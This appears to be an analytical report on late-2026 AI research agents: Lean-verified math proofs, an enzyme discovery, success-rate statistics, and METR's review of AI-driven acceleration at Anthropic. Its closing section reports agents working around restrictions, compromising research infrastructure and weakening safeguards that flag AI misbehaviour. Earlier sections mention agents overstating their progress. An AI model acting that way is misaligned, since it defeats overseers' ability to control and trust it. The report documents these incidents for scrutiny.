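In the same months that agents fell short in controlled tests of open-ended research, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. These discoveries show what long unsupervised runs can achieve at their best. But it is often unclear how much people contributed, because an announcement may describe the result in detail but give little information about who chose the question, who decided the next steps or how long the agents ran.

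### The local smoothing conjecture

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It is about how waves focus. Ripples that start at the edge of a round pond can form a sharp peak when they meet in the middle, but the peak soon disappears. The conjecture is that waves in general behave this way, so a wave is typically far less concentrated than it is at its peak.

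Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case of the conjecture in 2019, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). The models proved it in every dimension, and the key step was constructing a new auxiliary differential equation. Their proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction.

OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a version in Lean, a widely used proof checker, the next day. It published both on October 26. These dates don't show how long the models had been searching.

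Mathematicians had chosen this question long before and knew it mattered because they had worked out what would follow from it. The models produced the proof, and OpenAI then asked outside experts how to release it. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls such manuscripts a form of "raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding.

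### A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Every whole number greater than 1 splits into primes in only one way, such as 6 = 2 × 3. This can fail in larger number systems. If we add √−5 to the whole numbers, for example, 6 also factors as (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). The *class group* measures how badly unique factorization fails in a number system.

In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of class groups. One of their predictions is that the class groups of number systems built from square roots of negative numbers contain, on average, exactly 2 elements that give 1 when raised to the fifth power.

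Mathematicians had proved the matching statement for third powers in 1971. *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (凤凰网, 2026) explains that for fifth powers they couldn't even show that the average had an upper limit. The best earlier bound, from 2000, let the average grow roughly with the fourth root of the size of the systems. For sizes up to a trillion, it allowed an average of about 1,000.

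In December 2026, Google DeepMind's agents proved a 42-year-old mathematical conjecture that a particular average is 2. The agents worked in two systems, Cogentic and Aletheia2, which ran on an internal version of Gemini 4. Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and visiting researcher at DeepMind, guided them and was the only human collaborator. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cogentic generated the arguments and wrote the main theorems in Lean, where they passed Lean's proof check.

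Pagano's share of the work is hard to judge from outside. Guidance could mean picking the problem and waiting for a result, or it could mean telling the agents after three days which of five approaches to drop, a one-sentence instruction that might matter more than any page of the proof.

A week earlier, Google had posted six papers that Cogentic wrote with no human involvement after the first prompt, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*. One paper gives a method for factoring whole numbers whose guaranteed speed beats a record from 1992. DeepMind would have to run the agents on the same conjecture without Pagano, preferably several times, to find out what he added.

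### An algorithm that people verified

If an engineer has to connect fifty towns by cable and knows the price of each possible link, the *minimum spanning tree* is the cheapest set of links that joins them all. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds it in time proportional to the number of possible links, without making random choices. Computer scientists had been looking for such an algorithm for decades.

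The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, quoted them that month in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This question was also an old one, but here the three verified the model's work themselves, and they also simplified and clarified it.

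"Minimal" is a judgment, and authors may disagree about what counts as an intellectual contribution. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), a related paper from the same month, has a more detailed account of who did what. It is about how to choose a spanning tree so that no link gets too congested. Claude Opus 5.5 discovered the first algorithm. The authors then simplified one of its main components, replaced another, connected a second result to earlier work, verified everything and wrote the manuscript.

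Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reported in early November that mathematicians were racing to simplify AI proofs. This work takes skill, and there is now a lot of it. People who simplify a proof come to understand it, which they might not if they only ran a proof checker.

### A proof checker in place of a supervisor

Lean users write a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether the agent ran for an hour or a month, and however many approaches it abandoned. An agent may ignore evidence, forget its instructions or exaggerate its progress, as agents did in the controlled tests. These faults can waste its time, but they can't make Lean accept a false theorem.

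In 2016, Henry Yuen proved that when players who share entangled quantum particles play many copies of a game at once, their chance of winning them all falls as the number of copies grows. He couldn't prove that it falls exponentially, but an OpenAI model later did. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that the proof was correct because it had a Lean version, and expected to need some time to digest it. He had tried GPT-5.5 on the same problem a month earlier, and it hadn't made much progress.

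Lean checks only the theorem that someone has written down for it, so a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, which can be easy. For example, in October an OpenAI model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a trick. An author could also cheat by adding an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, but Cogentic added none of its own.

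A paper may also contain more than its formal version covers. On December 4, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also matches it in a finer sense that matters for calculus. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof of one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the six accompanying manuscripts also include a proof that infinitely many such spaces exist, which the check of a single space doesn't cover.

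The Lean check is most useful when anyone can repeat it. OpenAI published the Lean code for local smoothing along with the proof. DeepMind had not released its code for Cohen–Lenstra when Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) appeared, so other mathematicians still had to read 261 pages to check the proof themselves.

Lean also can't show where an idea came from. In September, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes predict infinite speeds. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and a colleague, Levent Alpöge, were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied this, according to Scientific American. Lean had certified that the proof was correct, but only records of the work could show who had chosen its direction.

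### An enzyme system with no known function

Also in September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR systems to cut up the DNA of viruses that infect them, and biologists have adapted some of these systems to edit genes. If all 950 agents ran throughout, they did nearly 20,000 hours of work in total, but none worked for longer than 21 hours.

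A program can confirm that the genes are in the databases and differ from known ones, but biologists have to produce the enzymes and test them in a laboratory to learn what they do. As of early October, nobody knew the function of this system. It might become a useful tool, or it might do nothing that matters outside the bacteria that carry it.

Biologists also disputed whether the finding was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, according to CNN's October report *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

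Anthropic says it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, The New York Times reported in September. If so, the Copenhagen work could not have reached the model or the biologists through user transcripts, the most obvious route. The overlap alone doesn't show a leak, since two groups that search the same databases for similar patterns may well find the same thing.

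Anthropic's statement doesn't answer Mestre's point about guidance. A biologist who tells the agents to look for unfamiliar enzymes beside a particular kind of gene has already done much of the discovering, even if the agents do all the searching, but the agents deserve most of the credit if they are told only to find something interesting. Readers could tell which is closer to the truth from the prompts and full logs.

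Agents in other biological work can also finish long before anyone can check their findings. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes a project in which researchers working with PerturbAI and Scripps Research ran thousands of agents on existing data from millions of mouse brain cells. The agents took 32 minutes to analyze the data and identify possible biological mechanisms, which scientists now have to test. If testing one mechanism takes three months, doubling the agents' speed would barely shorten the whole process, because it would save only 16 minutes.

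### Old problems and new questions

Local smoothing, the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture and the spanning-tree problem were all decades old, and mathematicians and computer scientists had already decided they were worth solving. The proofs are therefore weak evidence that an agent can find equally good questions itself. Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem is important, so an agent could produce a million verified but trivial theorems about the digits of randomly chosen numbers.

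Solving an old problem requires choosing what to try next. To prove a hard theorem, an agent has to propose intermediate statements, try to prove them, and drop the ones that don't help. These statements are, in a sense, follow-up questions. The new equation in the local smoothing proof must have come from choices like these.

The mathematical results count against the view that AI systems can't direct an investigation at all. But unlike the agents in the shadow evaluations, the mathematical agents had a clear target. An intermediate statement is useful if it leads to the theorem, and a checker can confirm when the agent has proved it.

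In at least one case, a model proposed a stronger statement for researchers to prove. *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams–Tutte Theorem* (2026) describes how researchers working on a topic they had chosen asked GPT-6 Astra whether their result could be improved. They had proved that certain networks contain (1 − ε)k spanning trees with two desirable properties, where ε is a small number. If k is 100 and ε is 0.05, that guarantees 95 trees. After a long exploration, the model suggested that all k trees were possible and offered an approach. The researchers then proved this in a substantially different way.

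People also still do much of the work of interpreting results. The October release that contained the local smoothing proof also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-held belief about how much time certain computing problems must take. Hundreds of papers had assumed it was true. OpenAI asked three experts, two of whom had helped to formulate the hypothesis, to lead the study and explanation of the disproof. Researchers now have to work out which tasks computers can do faster than anyone thought, and they can't use a checker to decide which tasks to look at first.

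Some mathematicians object to this division of labor. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that an advisory group of mathematicians asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI declined, arguing that it needs such tests to develop better tools for science.

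### Successes without a success rate

A list of discoveries doesn't show how often AI systems succeed, because companies have little reason to announce the problems their models failed to solve. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which no one had made progress for at least a decade, and put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

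theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumor that there were about 500 problems. If that is right, and each failure cost as much as each success, OpenAI spent about $1 million on ten proofs, or $100,000 per proof.

OpenAI disclosed more about its next large release, on October 6. It published results on 372 open problems and said it had given the model about 4,000. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The average result used as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The success rate depends on what counts as a success. The October counts below come from Leech and colleagues' percentages.

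| Results counted | Problems tried | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August: published solutions | About 500 (rumor) | 10 | 2% |
| October: all published results | About 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| October: problems solved in full | About 4,000 | About 234 | 6% |
| October: results with a complete Lean proof | About 4,000 | About 156 | 4% |

The rate also depends on which problems people choose. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a 45% success rate. With the same model, a company can raise the rate by picking easier problems or lower it by including thousands that nobody expects to solve.

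The share of problems solved also depends on how many times the model tries each one. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each of ten independent tries will solve 1 − 0.99¹⁰ of the problems, or nearly 10%. That is close to the October rate, so readers would need to know the number of runs per problem to tell such a model from one that solves 9% of problems on its first try.

In mathematics, a low success rate may not matter much. If a model produces 1,000 proofs and 93 are right, the proof checker Lean can easily pick out the 93. A human reviewer who accepted all 93 and caught 95% of the bad proofs would still let through about 45 bad ones, so about a third of the accepted proofs would be wrong. In biology, each candidate may need its own experiment. At the same success rate, a laboratory that tested one candidate a week would make a real discovery about every eleven weeks on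 average.

Within four days of the October 6 release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics. They found that only ten of the results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For the other 362, outsiders can't tell whether a prompt contained just the problem or also a hint about how to solve it.

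A better way to measure success is to choose the problems in advance and publish every attempt. OpenAI did this in February 2026 for First Proof, a set of ten research problems that leading mathematicians had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten, so that failures would count too. Ten problems give only a rough estimate, but the method would also work for biology. Anthropic could list twenty database searches before starting them, publish the instructions for each, and later report how many led to an enzyme that did something new in the laboratory.

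## Agents at work inside AI companies

OpenAI's researchers give ordinary work to agents every day, and the company's logs contain both the failures and the successes. A success rate calculated from these logs therefore includes failures, which announcements of discoveries leave out. The tasks are also work that somebody wanted done, whereas METR's tasks exist to test models. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and outsiders can't inspect the logs.

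### How OpenAI scores delegated tasks

In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for its researchers' sessions with coding agents from January to July. It counts anyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The data cover most but not all of these employees' agent use.

OpenAI grouped the tasks by difficulty, based on the estimated time a person would need for each. An AI agent that labels sessions, called an "agentic classifier", then judged whether the coding agent had succeeded. Such a classifier may wrongly record a success when an agent overstates its results, as both agents did in Epoch AI's test of whether they could reinvent a training method.

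OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a "ground truth outcome", which probably favors verifiable tasks. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks had a clear outcome and the agent succeeded in 28 of those 60, or 47%. Its success rate over all 100 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%, depending on how it did on the other 40.

### Success by length and kind of work

In November, OpenAI used an updated method to compare agents' results from March and October. EconoTimes reports that the share of tasks agents finished without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours.

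METR's logistic curve can turn these rates into rough time horizons. Suppose a typical task lies at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, at 2.8 or 5.7 hours. In October the log-odds of success were ln(0.46/0.54) = −0.16 at 2.8 hours and ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62 at 5.7 hours. The second length is double the first, so the slope β is 0.46 per doubling of task length, and the 50% time horizon is about 2 hours 13 minutes.

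| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted success, 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unassisted success, 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months reported for benchmark tasks. The 80% horizon hardly changed, but it is far less reliable because estimating it requires extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 34% or 36% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 20 or 13 minutes, respectively, while the 50% horizon would still be about 2.2 hours.

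These rates exclude successes that needed human help. If half of all October successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed help, roughly as in the September analysis, agents completed about 70% of those tasks with or without help.

How often agents succeed depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and answers users' requests.

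This difference doesn't fit a simple division between verifiable and open-ended work, since a program can measure whether serving code is fast and correct. Perhaps serving code has to meet stricter standards and fit into a larger system. The 79% may also overstate the agent's ability. If 79% of training runs had no problems, an agent that always reported "no problems" would be right 79% of the time.

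OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. If researchers learn which tasks agents can handle and delegate more of those, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. The rate can also fall while agents improve. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones, and one task in five is hard. Its overall rate is 60%. If a better agent succeeds on 80% and 30%, but researchers trust it with more hard tasks, so that three in five are hard, the overall rate falls to 50%.

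### The research intern

OpenAI's automated "research intern" works under human direction, which matters for tasks that take people several days. On the October curve, an agent working alone would finish a task that takes a person 24 working hours, or three days, only about 17% of the time. A researcher who checks and corrects its work could expect it to succeed more often.

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company's stated aim for 2028 is an automated researcher that would also work under human supervision.

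Some of the clearest evidence that the intern is useful is that OpenAI's researchers now ask their colleagues for less technical help. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also post less in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests have gone instead. Staff say that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure.

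However, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), staff interviewed for the November post criticized agents' research judgment and "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work. They said the ideas OpenAI sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra had come from people, but that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last.

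This suggests that agents have begun to contribute ideas to work that matters to the company. But "helped to generate" could describe an agent that proposed an experiment nobody had thought of, or one that plotted data in which a person then noticed a pattern. Only the first would be evidence that the agent chose a good question itself.

### Run time and what it produces

OpenAI's agents run for 3.1 agent-workdays for every day that its researchers work. Fortune reported this as more than three days of research output, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that scientific output grows in proportion to running time. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025.

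The Rundown AI reports that by October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day, which is only possible with more than one agent running at a time. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once.

Anthropic's study of Claude Code is better evidence of how long one agent runs in ordinary use. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, though the study predates the models of late 2026.

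The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth more than $600 at list prices by mid-August and $2,400 in October. EconoTimes reports that the October figure was 62% higher than September's, but OpenAI noted that switching to more expensive models can account for part of such a rise.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents do as much as ten without, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. But the choice was hypothetical, and people who use a tool all day may misjudge what they could do without it.

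### Benchmark horizons 33 times as long

In his November essay, Ramez Naam argues that company records like OpenAI's contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark-based horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Google's data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its test results.

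In a second comparison in the essay, Naam puts the 80% horizon of the best models on September 1 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is plausible, since the two October success rates gave 16 minutes.

The benchmark figures are also estimates. Naam takes a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale, and converts it into the horizon the model would probably have on METR's tasks. If the internal horizons are the same in both comparisons, the ratios of 33 and 41 imply benchmark horizons of 6.6 and 6.2 hours.

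One check on these conversions is the report that recent models complete tasks that take humans about 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be eight hours if it is a fifth as long, as it was for most earlier models, or four hours if it is a tenth as long, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6. Naam's figures lie between the two. Four and eight hours are 20 and 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so 33 is a reasonable estimate of the ratio.

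The larger ratios, 133 and 177, are a less fair test of the benchmarks because they compare the best model available from any company with records from two companies whose staff may have been using weaker models.

The gap between the benchmark and internal horizons also depends on the success rate used. At a 50% success rate, a benchmark horizon of 40 hours would be about 18 times OpenAI's internal horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes. Naam's claim that the internal horizon is growing much more slowly than forecasts predict also depends on the success rate, because he uses the 80% horizon from June to October. The internal 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold between March and October, although part of that rise could come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate.

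### Why the horizons differ

METR and OpenAI may be measuring human time differently. METR uses the time a capable newcomer would need, and its maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers on code they knew. If OpenAI's estimates describe its experienced staff, a task that takes them 12 minutes would take a newcomer between one hour and 3 hours 36 minutes, and Naam's ratio would fall from 33 to between about 2 and 7. This could explain most of the gap, but the range of 5 to 18 comes from a small set of tasks, and OpenAI's September description of its method refers only to the time "a human" would take, without specifying that person's experience.

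A benchmark task also has complete instructions and a fixed target, while a researcher who asks an agent to "find out why this run is slow" may leave out something that every colleague knows. If the researcher adds it later, the run no longer counts as an unassisted success. METR's contractors and agents don't face this problem because METR writes the instructions to be complete. Naam is right that real work is messier in this respect, and the failures matter to anyone who hopes to delegate that work.

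Some critics have objected that the records include impossible tasks. Such tasks affect the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of the tasks OpenAI's researchers delegated in October were impossible, agents would have succeeded 54% and 41% of the time on the rest, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 33.

Errors by the classifier would have a similar effect. If it mislabeled one in ten successes and one in ten failures, a true success rate of 45% would appear as 46%, but a true rate of 90% would appear as 82%. An agent that was quite reliable on short tasks would seem to barely reach the 80% level.

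Delegation can bias the comparison in either direction. Staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But researchers presumably also keep the tasks they expect agents to fail, so agents' success rate on delegated tasks could be higher than it would be on all of the researchers' work.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, an omission he calls irresponsible. Anthropic has published a different measure and gave METR access to much more information.

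### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one example, Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the repair, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

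Claude could still count as leading the task despite that engineer's decision, so the 26% reflects a lower standard than unassisted success. Anthropic also weights tasks by human working time. If Claude led one 26-hour task and people led 74 one-hour tasks, Claude's share would be 26%, although it led only one of the 75 tasks. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself.

The share rose quickly, and some forecasters have extended the trend. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly come near full automation by the end of that year. The projected date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February through 26% in August reaches 90% around December 2027, but an S-shaped curve through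 the same points reaches it in about February 2027. Both projections assume that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already leads.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's progress from August to October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's small team spent eleven weeks reviewing data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

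METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

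Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The estimate also rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR included unreleased internal models. Mowshowitz notes that the results for public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in pace. The results for internal models make that explanation less plausible.

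METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has gone from one unit a year to two, AI would account for 0.8 of the additional unit. Progress without AI would be 1.2 units a year, so AI would be multiplying the rate by about 1.7. OpenAI's survey gave the same factor, but both numbers rest on judgment and may match by coincidence.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR had no similar company without AI agents for comparison, so it can't easily separate the effect of AI from other effects, such as that of a few good ideas people had in the same months.

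Agents could double the speed of research without being able to direct it. Suppose coding and running experiments take 60% of a project's time, and deciding what to do takes 40%. If agents make the first part six times as fast, it shrinks to 10% of the original time, and the whole project takes half as long, even if people still make every decision. If coding and experiments took no time at all, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast as before, and any further speed-up would have to come from faster decisions.

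The evidence about such bottlenecks is hard to assess. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible obstacles. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

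METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it describes the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore have the judgment of an outside group that saw more evidence than they can. The redacted evidence may be stronger than the published evidence and still not be decisive. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together.

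Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this acceleration at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects such a pace and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Later that week, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed it. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment.

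METR also reviewed the company's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### Agents that work around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Usually, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

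OpenAI has had similar problems. On July 20, it temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In October it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes. These cases show that unattended agents sometimes ignore limits, but they can't show how often.

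A high unassisted success rate could hide the fact that agents are working around restrictions. A run may count as a success if the agent works around a restriction and finishes the task, but it counts as a failure if the agent stops and asks a person what to do, because it needed help.
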